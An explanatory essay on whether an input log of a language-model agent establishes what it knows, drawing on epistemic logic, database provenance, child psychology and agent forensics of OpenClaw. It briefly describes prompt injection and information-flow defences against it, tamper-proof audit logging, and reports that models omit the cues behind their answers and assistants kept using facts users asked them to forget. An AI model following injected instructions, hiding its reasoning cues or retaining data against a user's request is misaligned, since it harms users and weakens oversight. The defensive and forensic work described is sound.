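# Whether a record of an agent's inputs can tell us what the agent knows

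## The question, the terms and a running example

An input record, or provenance record, is a log of what an agent received, from where and when. For a software agent built around a language model, the entries are messages, files, search results and the output of programs the agent ran, and sometimes the model's training text. People consult these records when something has gone wrong and they need to establish what the agent knew. Work relevant to whether a list of inputs can establish this comes from several fields, including mathematical logic, database research, psychology and experiments on language models.

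*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026), a digital forensics paper, examines the files that OpenClaw, an open-source personal AI assistant, leaves on its user's disk. One stage of the paper's procedure is to reconstruct "what the agent knew". Suppose that an investigator, unlike a real one, has a complete log of every message and file the agent received, with arrival times. The agent has done something expensive, and the investigator must say what it knew when it acted. The investigator might take two shortcuts, assuming that the agent knew every fact in the log and that it didn't know any fact missing from it.

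Each shortcut rests on a different claim. Completeness is the claim that everything the agent knows traces back to an entry in the record, and uptake is the claim that the agent knows everything the entries contain. Let R be the set of statements in the record and K the set of statements the agent knows. In their strictest form, completeness is K ⊆ R and uptake is R ⊆ K. Neither implies the other. If a clerk knows only what is in the papers he receives, but skims half of them, completeness holds and uptake fails. Uptake holds without completeness if he learns everything in the papers and also remembers some school geography. The investigator needs both claims to infer K directly from R.

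### How a language-model agent works

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a continuation, one short piece at a time. Its output depends on its weights, its context and some chance in the choice of words. The weights are numbers, billions of them in any large model, that training adjusts until the model predicts an enormous body of text well. Once the model is in use, they ordinarily stay the same from one conversation to the next. The context is the text and other data the model receives when it produces an answer, including the developer's instructions, the user's question, the conversation so far and any attached documents. If a model can supply a fact that its context lacks, that fact is part of its parametric knowledge ("parameters" is another word for weights).

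A model by itself only produces text. An agent is a model plus ordinary software that runs it in a loop. In Gruber and Hilgert's description, new input enters the context, the model selects the next step, the software carries out that step with a tool, and the result is added to the context for the next round. A tool is any program the model can call, such as a web search, a calendar or a command line.

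The model's weights stay fixed while the agent works, so the agent needs somewhere to write down what it will have to remember later. OpenClaw mostly uses plain text files for this. It instructs the agent to read the two most recent daily logs when a session starts, and it automatically inserts a curated memory file into the context. It can also index the memory files so that the agent can search them by meaning. Saved memory affects an answer only once some of it is back in the context. A document can therefore be in the agent's files, with a log entry showing that it arrived, while none of it is in the model's context. In long sessions, OpenClaw also replaces older parts of the context with a summary, so any detail the summary omits is no longer in the context.

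### Two memos and an appendix

Suppose an agent works as an office assistant, and its log for one morning has three entries. Memo 1 includes the sentence "We signed the contract in Lisbon." Memo 2 includes the sentence "The meeting is in the city where we signed the contract." The third entry is a sixty-page appendix to the contract, and one line of it states that the notary's office closes at noon on Fridays. All of this information is true and was in the agent's context, but nobody asked about the notary.

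| Fact | Where it is in the log | What else the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| The parties signed the contract in Lisbon | Memo 1, in so many words | Nothing beyond taking in the memo |
| The meeting is in Lisbon | In neither memo alone; it follows from the two together | One step of inference |
| The meeting is in Portugal's capital | Nowhere; the memos yield only the city | The same inference, and from the weights the fact that Lisbon is the capital |
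| The notary's office closes at noon on Fridays | One line of the appendix | Some use of that line, which the agent never made |

The place of signing gives no trouble, provided the agent took in Memo 1. The place of the meeting already breaks strict completeness, since an agent that has put the memos together knows a statement that appears nowhere in R. A defender of completeness can reply that the conclusion still traces to the log, because one can point to the two entries that produced it. That seems a fair repair, but it has a price. Far more follows from a pile of documents than anyone ever works out, so the loosened claim tells the investigator what the agent was in a position to conclude and leaves open whether it did so. (Logicians mark the difference with the terms implicit and explicit knowledge.)

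The repair doesn't account for the model's knowledge of Portugal's capital. The memos imply nothing about capitals without the premise that Lisbon is one, and the model got that premise from training. One could widen the record to include the training data, where many documents presumably mention it. But the record would then hold a vast quantity of text, and few people would suppose that the model knows every statement in it. Widening the record therefore makes completeness easier to believe but uptake harder, and trimming it to what the agent surely absorbed has the reverse effect.

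The log shows only that the agent received the notary's hours. If someone had asked when the office closes, the agent might well have found the line and answered. But if it had booked a visit for Friday at three, when the office is closed, people would have said it didn't know the hours. Whether it "knew" them depends partly on facts about the agent that aren't in the log, and partly on what "know" means.

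### Knowing, believing and answering correctly

One difference between knowledge and belief is that only knowledge has to be true. *Knowledge before belief ascription?* (Rakoczy and Proft, 2022) uses the standard term "factive" for states of mind with this requirement. If Memo 1 is wrong and the signing took place in Porto, an agent that relies on the memo believes the signing was in Lisbon but does not know it. The log entry would be the same whether the memo was right or wrong. Uptake can therefore fail because of an error in the source as well as through inattention, so an investigator who has shown that the agent absorbed a memo still has to check whether the memo is correct.

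Most philosophers think truth isn't enough for knowledge either. Suppose both memos are wrong. The signing was in Porto, and the meeting is in a different city, which happens to be Lisbon. An agent that reasons carefully from the memos concludes that the meeting is in Lisbon and is right by luck.

The ability to produce a correct answer is weaker still. An agent might reply "Lisbon" only because no other city appears in its context. One correct reply cannot distinguish this agent from one that connected the memos, though a test that also mentions Madrid and Oslo in passing could. Children are slow to make this distinction for other people. In *Understanding Inference as a Source of Knowledge* (Pillow, Hill and Boyce, 2000), children rated how certain a puppet was of a toy's color. Most 4- to 6-year-olds rated it no more certain after it had looked at the toy or inferred the color than after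 it had guessed. Most 8- and 9-year-olds distinguished guessing from looking and inferring.

Research fields use "know" in different senses, and some of their apparent disagreements are only about what the word means. In epistemic logic, the mathematical study of knowledge, an agent knows whatever is true in every situation compatible with its local state, meaning everything inside the agent at that moment that can affect what it does next. What the agent knows in this sense must be true, but the agent need not have worked it out. If its state preserves both memos, and such memos are never wrong, the agent knows the meeting is in Lisbon even if it has never drawn that conclusion. Experiments on language models more often score a model's answers to questions, so "knows" comes close to "can produce the right answer when asked". Researchers who examine a model's internal activity use the word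 for information they can find there, even if the model never expresses it. Data lineage, the study of the sources and steps from which a piece of data was derived, needs no notion of knowing.

Forensic usage, by contrast, is closer to possession than to knowledge. Gruber and Hilgert's category for evidence about what an agent knows covers stored material such as saved memories, user profiles and search indexes. By that standard, the agent knew the notary's hours if it had saved the appendix. A logician would agree as long as the line was still part of the agent's state, while a researcher who scores answers would want to ask the agent first. The investigator presumably wants more than possession, namely a truth that the agent could use when it acted.

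### How people judge what others know

People commonly infer what someone knows from what that person has had access to. If a colleague was in the room when the boss announced a merger, we assume the colleague knows about it. Even young children do this. *Who Peeked?*, a study of how children explain improbable success, cites earlier experiments in which children of 3 and 4 credited a person with knowing about a hidden object if that person had just seen it or heard about it. Children also judge by performance, and credit more knowledge to someone who names objects correctly. Rakoczy and Proft report ample evidence that children keep track of who has had access to an event before they keep track of false beliefs.

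Inference is harder for young children to understand. In 1987 the psychologists Beate Sodian and Heinz Wimmer published an experiment on it, *Children's Understanding of Inference as a Source of Knowledge*. *Problems with the Seeing = Knowing Rule* (Friedman, Griffin and colleagues, 2003) describes the design. A transparent container held balls that were all the same color. An observer heard that one of them would go into a bag, but left before it was moved. When the observer came back, the experimenters asked the child whether this person knew the color of the ball in the bag. The right answer is yes, since only one color was possible. Children under 6 answered that the observer didn't know, although they could work out the color themselves when they took the observer's place. *Children's Understanding of Cognitive Cuing* (Sodian and Schneider, 1990) summarizes the finding that young children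 call a person ignorant even when that person plainly has the premises from which the conclusion follows. An auditor makes the same mistake by concluding that an agent couldn't have known the meeting was in Lisbon because the record has no entry reading "the meeting is in Lisbon".

Some psychologists explained the result with two rules. Under the Access Rule, seeing or hearing about something leads to knowing it. Under the No-Access Rule, a person who has neither seen nor heard about something doesn't know it. If we replace seeing and hearing with "an entry in the log", the Access Rule becomes uptake and the No-Access Rule becomes the strict form of completeness. Children also make errors that fit the Access Rule. In a 1988 experiment by Sodian, a piece of chocolate went into one of three drawers, two of them red, and an observer who had not watched learned only that it was in "the red drawer".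 Until about age 6, children judged that the observer knew where it was.

Friedman and colleagues doubt that children follow these rules. In both the ball task and the drawer task, the observer misses the event and gets an indirect or incomplete message about it. Children using the Access Rule should say the observer knows in both tasks, and those using the No-Access Rule should say the observer doesn't know in either, yet children deny knowledge in one task and grant it in the other. Friedman and colleagues think it more likely that children misjudge how much a listener can work out from a message. This explanation fits both results better than the rules do. It also applies to logs, where the arrival of an entry matters less than what a reader could work out from it.

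Their own data make the rules look even weaker. They tested 72 children, 24 each at ages 3, 4 and 5. In one scenario a puppet watched a toy car go under one box and then under another, briefly left the room, and came back to find nothing had moved. The puppet therefore knew where the car was. The main analysis kept only the 29 children who had correctly predicted the puppet's false belief in a companion task and who always knew where the car really was. Fifteen of them said that the puppet was ignorant in all three scenarios, including this one, and only six answered correctly throughout. Vrouxaki, Freeman and colleagues (1999), in *Inference neglect and ignorance denial*, point to the opposite error, in which children claim to know things they have neither seen nor inferred. So "seeing is knowing" is too simple a theory of how children judge who knows what. The narrower finding, that young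 children often fail to credit others with inferred knowledge, doesn't depend on that theory.

The age at which this changes varies with the method. Sodian and Schneider gave 48 children a hiding game instead of interview questions. The child hid pictures of people, such as a policeman, in small wooden houses, each labeled with a picture, and had to make the search easy for a friendly king and hard for a burglar. A child who understands that others can infer a location puts the policeman in the house with the police car for the king, and somewhere else for the burglar. Three of the sixteen 4-year-olds, eight of the sixteen 5-year-olds and fifteen of the sixteen 6-year-olds hid the pictures this way. Rai and Mitchell (2006), in *Children's Ability to Impute Inferentially Based Knowledge*, found that 5-year-olds already take account of another person's access to premises.

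Adults have a better method than checking who saw what. Perner (1994), in *The Necessity and Impossibility of Simulation*, discusses the case of Sven, who believes that all Italians like pasta and hears that Maria is Italian. To find out what Sven will now believe about Maria, we can draw the conclusion ourselves and attribute it to him. An investigator can treat the memos the same way and will get "the meeting is in Lisbon" at once. The method assumes that the other party reasons by the same rules and has the same background knowledge. The second assumption is easy to overlook. An investigator who moves from "Lisbon" to "Portugal's capital" has used geography learned at school, and nothing in the log shows whether the agent knew it too. Perner adds that working through someone's premises gives only the content of a possible belief. An investigator needs other evidence to tell whether the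 person knows it, believes it or is only pretending. For the office agent, that would have to include evidence that it ever put the two memos together.

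## How an agent's inputs are recorded

Databases can record which entries were combined to produce an answer, which the office agent's log does not. A relational database stores facts as rows in tables, and a query is an instruction for selecting and combining those rows. Lineage, or provenance, links each row in the answer to the stored rows used to produce it.

Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, explain provenance with the example of a travel website. One table lists travel agencies and their phone numbers, and another lists the tours they sell. A query asks for the name and phone number of every agency with a boat tour. HarborCruz is in the answer because of two rows, its entry in the agency table and its one boat tour. BayTours has two boat tours, and either one, together with its agency entry, would be enough to put it in the answer. An early definition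 of lineage pools all three BayTours rows in one set, so a reader can't tell that BayTours would still be in the answer if one of its tours were removed.

*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes the source data that influenced a row's existence (why-provenance) from the locations the data came from (where-provenance). The where-provenance of BayTours' phone number is a single cell in the agency table. Its why-provenance also includes a boat tour, because without one the number wouldn't be in the answer.

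The same distinction applies to "the meeting is in Lisbon". The word "Lisbon" comes from Memo 1, but the conclusion also depends on Memo 2, which connects Lisbon to the meeting. An auditor who searches the log for "Lisbon" will find Memo 1 but miss Memo 2.

### Provenance polynomials

*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) introduced a notation that keeps more of this information. It gives every stored row its own variable. It multiplies the variables of rows that the query combines, and adds the products when several combinations lead to the same answer row. Each answer row then has a polynomial that shows how the query produced it.

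To apply this to the memos, we treat each one as a stored fact and write the inference as a query: if the parties signed the contract in some city, and the meeting is in the city where they signed, return that city as the place of the meeting. If we call the two memos m1 and m2, the expression for "the meeting is in Lisbon" is m1·m2, where the product means that the query needs both memos. If a third memo, m3, states outright that the meeting is in Lisbon, and the query also accepts direct statements, the expression becomes m1·m2 + m3. The sum means that either the first two memos together or the third alone is enough.

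A plain list of the three memos would lose this structure. In an example from Green and colleagues, two answer rows both depend on the stored rows r and s. Their polynomials are 2r² + rs and 2s² + rs, where the exponent means that the query used a row twice and the coefficient counts the ways it did so. If r is unreliable, the first answer has no support left, because every term contains r, but the term 2s² still supports the second.

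An auditor can also check whether the conclusion still has support by replacing each variable with 1 if the memo is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and reading multiplication as "and" and addition as "or". If Memo 1 is wrong and Memo 3 is correct, m1·m2 + m3 equals 1, so the conclusion still has support. To count derivations, the auditor instead replaces each variable with the number of copies of that memo on file and uses ordinary arithmetic. Two copies of Memo 1 and one each of Memos 2 and 3 give 2·1 + 1 = 3 derivations.

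Probabilities need a little more care. The variables then stand for events, with multiplication meaning "both" and addition meaning "at least one". If the three memos are correct with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, independently of one another, the chance that at least one derivation rests on correct memos is 1 − (1 − 0.72)(1 − 0.5) = 0.86. (Adding 0.72 and 0.5 directly would give 1.22, which can't be a probability.)

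Green and colleagues proved that this kind of substitution works for any query that selects, combines and merges rows without subtracting one table from another. Computing the polynomial once and then substituting values gives the same result as running the query on rows that carried those values from the start. The values must form a commutative semiring, which means roughly that addition and multiplication follow the rules of school algebra, without subtraction.

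### Why the query has to be known

All of this depends on having a written query. The software processes the query one operation at a time and updates the polynomial at each step, so it can track exactly which rows contributed to the result.

Cheney and colleagues show that provenance can depend on how a query is written, even when the answers do not. Suppose a table has the rows t = (1, 2) and t′ = (1, 3). One query copies every row. Another copies every row whose first value matches that of some row in the table, which is always true because each row matches itself. The two queries return the same answers on any table, but the first gives (1, 2) the polynomial t and the second gives it t² + t·t′. So even a perfect description of which outputs go with which inputs would not determine the provenance, and an outside observer of a language model has at best a description of that kind.

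Minimal witnesses are a part of the provenance that doesn't depend on how the query is worded. A minimal witness is a set of rows that is enough to produce the answer, with no unnecessary rows, and equivalent queries have the same ones. For the three memos, the minimal witnesses are {m1, m2} and {m3}. But they only describe which rows would have been enough, so they are the same for an agent that read only Memo 3 and an agent that worked the answer out from the first two memos.

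It is also easy to defend the claim that a database's record of inputs is complete. To return "the meeting is in Portugal's capital", a query needs a row c stating that Lisbon is the capital, and the polynomial becomes m1·m2·c. Whoever writes the query could put that fact in the query instead, but then an auditor could read it there. A language model's weights determine how the model combines its inputs and also supply facts of their own, and nobody can read either from the weights the way one reads a query.

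### Recording what an agent does

The best-known general format for recording provenance is PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium. Its three basic categories are entities (data), activities (processes), and agents (the people or software responsible). A PROV record is a graph that links each activity to the entities it used and generated, and links activities and entities to the agents responsible for them.

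*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to agents built on language models. It represents every call to a model as a separate activity, linked to the prompt, the response and a description of the model, including its provider and settings. When a tool run relies on the model's output, the graph links the run to that call. The software collects these records through a wrapper around the model and a marker that programmers attach to each tool.

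The demonstration uses a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The printer builds a part in layers, sometimes thousands of them. For each layer, a physics simulation explores possible control decisions, another program scores them, and an agent uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose one. The choice becomes part of the context for the next layer, so one bad decision can affect the layers after it. With the graph, an engineer can start from a faulty layer and trace it back through earlier decisions to the prompts and sensor readings behind them. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development.

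Souza and colleagues want such a graph to show which specific input data led an agent to a decision, but it can only trace the decision to a whole prompt. In terms of the polynomials, it records the variables but not the formula that combines them. For the office agent, the graph would contain one model call, one prompt with both memos and the sixty-page appendix, and one response. It would look the same if the model had ignored Memo 2 and guessed.

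Another weakness is that the records come from inside the agent's own program. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) argue in *K-Dense BYOK* that a record the agent could write itself would be no evidence about the agent. Their company's research assistant therefore has a separate component that adds a line to a log for every action the agent takes. The software only ever adds lines, and the agent has no tool for writing to the log. Each line gives the tool, its inputs, the time, the model in use and the files involved, with a fingerprint of each file. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if even one character changes. If somebody revised the appendix after the agent read it, the appendix's fingerprint would no longer match the one in the log.

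The recorder also labels each link between an action and a file according to the evidence for it. If a tool names the file it opens, the link is marked as observed. When the agent runs a command or script, the recorder compares the folder before and after, and marks a change as inferred if a neighboring action could have caused it. If the only evidence for a link is the model's statement, the link is permanently marked as declared. The comparison works better for outputs than for inputs, because a script can read a file without changing it. For each action, the recorder stores at most 4 kilobytes of a tool's arguments, with a shortened preview of anything longer.

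The version of a document an agent received can matter as much as whether it received the document at all. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that approves a supplier under a risk limit its company replaced a year earlier. The search index still contains the old policy alongside the new one, and no log shows which one the agent used. The paper proposes a system that records the version of every document that enters the context.

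Running an old search again may not recover the same information. Sulpovar and colleagues tested this with 50 queries on an artificial collection of 1,060 documents. When they repeated each query word for word, a common type of search by meaning, set up as a company might run it, gave varying results for 80% of the queries. Keyword search returned the same documents every time. The figures come from a paper promoting a product, but they are a good reason to log search results when they arrive.

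### Following labels through a model call

Information-flow control, a method from computer security, tracks influence more systematically. Software attaches labels to data and updates them whenever it combines or copies the data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use the method against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page and the agent follows them. If the labels show that untrusted text could have influenced an action, the software can block it.

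A rule called a join combines the labels of texts that are used together. If each label is the set of people who could have written a text, the join is the union. When Ann, Bob and Carl could have written one document, and Bob, Carl and Dora another, all four could have contributed to a text made from both. If the same labels instead list who may read each document, the join is the overlap, so only Bob and Carl may read the combined text.

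For the investigator's purposes, we can let a label be the set of log entries that may have influenced a piece of text, and combine labels by taking their union. Costa and colleagues' procedure then applies to the office agent as follows, where *a* stands for the appendix.

1. A tool reads Memo 1 and returns its text with the label {m1}.
2. The agent's software adds the text to the conversation history and joins its label to the label of the history. Once the agent has read both memos and the appendix, the history has the label {m1, m2, a}.
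3. The software sends the history to the model. Whatever the model returns gets the label of the whole history, joined with any label on the list of available tools.
4. If the model asks for a tool, for example to create a calendar entry, the request and all its arguments take the same label. The software checks them against its security policy and runs the tool only if they pass.
5. The tool's result gets the join of the labels on the request, the arguments and any stored data the tool reads. Anything the tool writes to storage gets this label too. The result goes into the history, and the procedure continues from step 2.

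The labels lose their precision in step 3. When a program joins two files, the software can record which files they were. A model processes its entire context in one computation, and no written rule shows that a given sentence of the output was based on Memo 1 and not on the appendix. Any part of the context might have affected any part of the response, so leaving a source off the label could miss a real influence. The only safe choice is to include them all. "The meeting is in Lisbon", "the notary's office closes at noon on Fridays" and even "good morning" therefore all get the label {m1, m2, a}.

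The labels then spread, because each response becomes part of the history and the next response inherits the history's whole label. If the agent writes a note to a memory file, the note takes the full label, and a later session that loads the file starts with that label. In the basic scheme, the history's label never shrinks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by computer security researchers, calls the result label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up with the label "everything", and treats the problem as unsolved. One remedy it suggests is to remove or alter an input and measure how the agent's actions change. Costa and colleagues cite another: identify the messages that seem to matter and generate the response again from those alone. The new response's shorter label is accurate because the model received only those messages.

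A label that has spread is still somewhat useful for what it leaves out. If Memo 2 is not on an answer's label, the model produced that answer without the text of Memo 2 or anything the software had marked as derived from it. This is weaker than it sounds, because the formal guarantee covers only data that moves directly, not what an observer could infer from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Costa and colleagues also treat the model as trusted and public, so facts from its weights add nothing to a label, and "the meeting is in Portugal's capital" would have the same label as "the meeting is in Lisbon".

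Broad labels also stop agents from doing useful work. Costa and colleagues ran GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. With no attack under way, enforcing the security policy on a basic agent cut its success rate from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 20% in the chat tasks. Success on the travel tasks hardly fell, because the policy permits many of the tools they require. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but the software blocks the payment once the agent has read an untrusted file.

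The researchers' improved system, FIDES, keeps untrusted text out of the main model's context. It stores the text in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name, which the model can pass to another tool. A separate model with no tools can answer questions about the contents, and the software can restrict its answer to yes or no. With the policy enforced, FIDES completed 52.5% of the banking tasks and 47.6% of the chat tasks, and the researchers counted no successful attacks.

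This design also matters for uptake. If a user asks such an agent to forward three emails, the agent can do it without the main model receiving their text. The tool log would still contain all three emails in full, with the time each arrived.

### What investigators can recover from OpenClaw

The records described so far come from systems designed to keep them, but investigators usually have to work with whatever the software happened to leave behind. Gruber and Hilgert wanted to know how much OpenClaw leaves.

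Gruber and Hilgert first read the program's source code to find out where it stores data. They then installed it on a virtual machine running Linux and carried out one action at a time, such as setting up the agent or sending it a message. After each action they copied the whole disk. Another program compared consecutive copies and listed every file that had appeared, disappeared or changed its name, contents or timestamps. After filtering out ordinary background activity, they opened the remaining files and compared them with the inputs they had supplied to check what each file preserved.

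Several kinds of file bear on what the agent knew.

| File | What it preserves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcript | Messages, replies, tool calls and their results, with times | Which of these were in the context at a given moment |
| Memory files | Daily notes and a curated summary of important facts | What the curated file contained at an earlier date |
| User profile | Details such as time zone, projects and preferences | When the agent learned each one |
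| Search index | Pieces of the memory files, arranged for search by meaning | Whether a search ever returned them |
| Session index | Sometimes, the names and lengths of the files inserted into the context | What those files said at the time |
| Received attachments | Documents, images and voice notes from the user | Whether the agent opened them |

The transcript is the most valuable of these files. It stores what the agent read, wrote or changed with its file tools, so it can also help an investigator recover old versions of the other files. For example, the investigator can go through those operations in order and rebuild a memory file roughly as it stood before the incident.

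The most serious gap is that OpenClaw doesn't save the assembled context, the complete text that the model received for a particular response. The investigator has to reconstruct it from instructions, memory files, conversation and tool descriptions, some of which will have changed since. The session index's list of inserted files is sometimes missing and sometimes reflects only the latest state. OpenClaw doesn't keep the full tool descriptions either. Its runtime logs can help show which tools the model had, but a cleanup routine deletes logs more than 24 hours old.

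When a summary replaces older parts of the context, the model may no longer see everything in the transcript. OpenClaw adds an entry to the transcript to mark where each summary occurs. Suppose the agent reads the contract appendix at nine, the software summarizes the conversation at eleven, and at two the agent books a notary for Friday afternoon. The transcript can still contain the full appendix, but at two the model was working from the summary, which may have left out the closing time. An investigator who overlooks the marker will think the agent still had information that was no longer in its context. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns that a summary can lose the date or identifier that a later action needs and still do well on general tests of recall.

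Edits from outside produce the opposite error, in which the agent has information that the record lacks. Suppose the user opens the curated memory file in a text editor and adds that this client always meets in Porto. The file enters the context automatically, so the agent never calls a tool to read it, and the transcript has no record of the new line. If the user later deletes the line, it is gone from the disk too, and the file's timestamp would show at most that someone had changed the file. The agent got this information from an ordinary file, not from the model's training.

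Running the agent again won't fill these gaps. Gruber and Hilgert repeated identical actions, keeping conditions as constant as they could, and got different traces. When asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks. They conclude that even a complete reconstruction of the inputs might leave more than one possible explanation of what the agent did.

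The transcript may also include text in which the model reasons toward its answer. For the office agent, a line connecting the two memos would be better evidence of inference than anything else in the log. But OpenClaw can save only what the model's provider sends, which for several leading models is a summary of the reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash informative. They also cite studies in which models often failed to mention the cues that had shaped their answers, so a missing line is only weak evidence that the agent didn't connect the memos.

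The study covers one fast-changing program on one operating system, and it looks only at files on disk, not working memory or network traffic. Engineering could close some of the gaps. The wrapper that Souza and colleagues use saves each prompt as it goes to the model, and a similar addition to OpenClaw would preserve the assembled context, including summaries and outside edits. That record still wouldn't show which parts of the context the model used.

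### Deleting a message and what came from it

Information can spread from the entry that introduced it to later entries, which makes it hard to delete. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) describes a user who tells an assistant that they live in Paris and later wants the assistant to forget it. Deleting that message and the reply that repeats it isn't enough, because later replies still contain clues that could reveal the city.

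Ohrimenko tried similar requests on commercial assistants. ChatGPT brought up a fact right after the user had asked it to forget that fact. Microsoft's Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories but kept using it, because the fact was still in the chat history. Google's Gemini let the user delete individual messages, but its own replies still contained the information.

Ohrimenko defines deletion by what was in the context for each reply. A message taints a reply if the context for that reply included the message itself or an earlier reply that the message had tainted. To delete a message, the system has to delete everything the message has tainted and keep the rest.

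Limiting the model to recent messages doesn't avoid the problem. In one example, the model receives only the last five messages, so message 1 is no longer in its context when it writes message 8. But message 8 still reveals where the user lives, because its context includes message 4, which the model wrote when it could still see message 1.

The rule is deliberately strict. If the office agent's user deletes Memo 1, the system must also delete the reply "the meeting is in Lisbon", and even a reply about the length of the appendix if Memo 1 was in the context at the time. Because labels spread in this way, deleting the first message of a conversation removes every later reply when each reply has the whole conversation as its context.

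Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, reduces the damage by giving the model only the most relevant earlier messages and keeping a graph of which messages went into each reply. Ohrimenko reports a high rate of successful deletion with little loss of usefulness. But the graph follows only information that passes through the model's context. If the user reads in a reply that the meeting is in Lisbon and types that into a new message, the graph doesn't link the reply to the new message.

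Deleting part of the record can leave an investigator with an incomplete account of what the agent knows, regardless of what is in the agent's weights. For example, Memo 1 may be gone from the record while a saved note still gives Lisbon as the meeting place. In OpenClaw, the missing entry may be recoverable, because deleting a session removes its transcript from the index and renames the file but leaves it on the disk.

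## When an input history fixes what an agent knows

Even with a complete input log, it would be unclear how much we could infer about what the agent knows. Epistemic logic lets us determine this exactly, because it defines knowledge by comparing what happened with everything else that could have happened. The computer scientists Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi set out the standard method, the runs-and-systems framework, in their 1995 book *Reasoning About Knowledge*.

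### Runs, points and local states

In *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, Halpern and O'Neill restate the framework and apply it to computer security. At each moment every agent is in some local state, which might include keys it had at the start, messages it has sent and received, and a clock reading. Anything else that matters belongs to the environment. The environment's state and the agents' local states together make up the global state, written (sₑ, s₁, …, sₙ) for n agents.

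A run is a complete possible history that assigns a global state to each time 0, 1, 2 and so on. A point (r, m) is time m in run r, and rᵢ(m) is agent i's local state at that point. A system is the set of all runs that could occur.

The definition of knowledge needs one more set. Kᵢ(r, m) contains every point (r′, m′) in the system at which agent i has the same local state as at (r, m), or in symbols

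Kᵢ(r, m) = {(r′, m′) : r′ᵢ(m′) = rᵢ(m)}.

Kᵢ(r, m) is the set of points that agent i can't tell apart from the actual point, (r, m). The agent knows a statement φ at (r, m) if φ is true at every point in this set. The actual point is always in the set, so whatever the agent knows is true. The smaller the set, the more the agent knows, because φ has to be true at fewer points. This definition describes implicit knowledge.

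### One bell and two visitors

Suppose the office agent receives and keeps the message "bell" whenever someone arrives at the front door. Only Ann or Ben could come, and never both on the same morning.

In one version of the office, Ben lives abroad and never visits. The system has two runs. Nobody comes in r₀, and Ann arrives at time 1 in r₁. Once the bell has rung, the agent's local state occurs only at points where Ann has arrived, so the agent knows that she has.

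In another version, Ben sometimes visits, which adds a run r₂ in which he arrives at time 1. Suppose the actual morning is still r₁, so Ann arrives, Ben stays at home, and the log has the same single entry. The set of points the agent can't tell apart now includes points in r₂, where Ann hasn't come, so the agent knows that Ann or Ben has arrived but not which.

The two mornings and their logs are identical. The agent's knowledge differs because of a visit that could have happened but didn't. The log doesn't record that possibility, so an investigator has to learn of it some other way, perhaps by asking whether Ben ever comes to the office.

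An agent can also learn from silence. If Ann always arrives before noon unless she is ill, an agent with a clock that has heard no bell by noon knows that she is ill. Halpern and O'Neill call a system synchronous if its agents always know the time, which means that an agent never has the same local state at two different times. If Ben visits only in the afternoon, an agent with a clock also knows that it was Ann who rang at nine in the morning. An input history therefore has to include the times of the messages and the stretches when nothing arrived.

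### Perfect recall

Suppose Ben, who sometimes visits the office, writes at eight that he isn't coming today, and his messages are never wrong. If the bell rings at nine and the agent still has his message, it knows that the visitor is Ann. But if the agent's software summarizes the conversation at half past eight and drops Ben's message, the agent is in the same local state at nine as on a morning when Ben didn't write and might be at the door. It no longer knows who has come, although someone reading the complete log could still rule Ben out.

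An agent that never loses information in this way has perfect recall. This means that at any two points the agent can't tell apart, it has gone through the same sequence of local states. The sequence omits immediate repetitions, so s, s, t, s becomes s, t, s. The agent's current state therefore determines this whole sequence.

An agent with perfect recall keeps its knowledge of any fact that stays true once it has become true, such as "Ann has arrived". This follows from a property that Halpern and O'Neill point out. If the agent can't distinguish its present point from some point in another run, then it couldn't distinguish each earlier moment in its own run from some moment at or before that point in the other run. Suppose the agent knew at nine that Ann had arrived, and consider any point it can't distinguish from the actual one at ten. At or before that point, the same run contains a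 moment that the agent couldn't distinguish from nine o'clock in its own run. Ann had arrived by that moment, because the agent knew at nine that she had. Since the fact stays true, she has arrived at every point the agent considers possible at ten, so the agent still knows it.

In *Anonymity and Information Hiding in Multiagent Systems*, Halpern and O'Neill write that almost all models of systems in the security literature assume perfect recall, mostly implicitly. The framework doesn't require this assumption; they note that an agent's local state need not encode its earlier ones.

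Whether a language-model agent has forgotten something depends partly on what we count as part of the agent. If Ben's message saying he isn't coming is gone from the context, but the agent can still search a saved transcript that includes it, the transcript is part of the agent's local state because it can affect what the agent does next. The agent still has implicit knowledge that Ben isn't coming, even if it never runs the search. A transcript that only the system's administrator can open is not part of the local state.

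### The complete record as an upper limit

Let w be the agent's starting state, including the model's weights, the software and any files it starts with. Let x be a perfect record of everything that has reached the agent since then, in order and with times. This includes any outside edits to a memory file and each random draw the model uses to choose its words. If nothing else affects the agent, w and x determine its local state, which we can write as f(w, x). The function f stands for everything the agent does with its inputs, including reading, summarizing and reasoning.

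1. Suppose the agent knows φ at a point where its starting state was w and its inputs were x. Its local state is f(w, x).
2. Take any other point in the system with the same w and x. The agent's local state there is also f(w, x).
3. The agent therefore can't tell the two points apart, and the second belongs to its set of indistinguishable points.
4. Because the agent knows φ, φ is true at every point in that set, including the second one.

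If an agent knows φ, then φ is true at every possible point with the same starting state and the same inputs. The complete record therefore sets an upper limit on implicit knowledge, because the agent can't know anything that the starting state and inputs leave open.

The argument holds for any f, however clever the agent's reasoning is. Thinking longer can help the agent work out what w and x already determine, but nothing beyond that. So inference, as in the case of the two memos, is not a counterexample to this version of completeness.

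An agent reaches the limit if f gives a different local state for each combination of w and x that can occur. If f gives the same state for several combinations, the agent can't distinguish the points that belong to them, so in that state it knows only what is true at all of those points. In the example with the lost message, "Ben wrote and then the bell rang" and "the bell rang" lead to the same state, so the agent knows only what is true on both kinds of morning.

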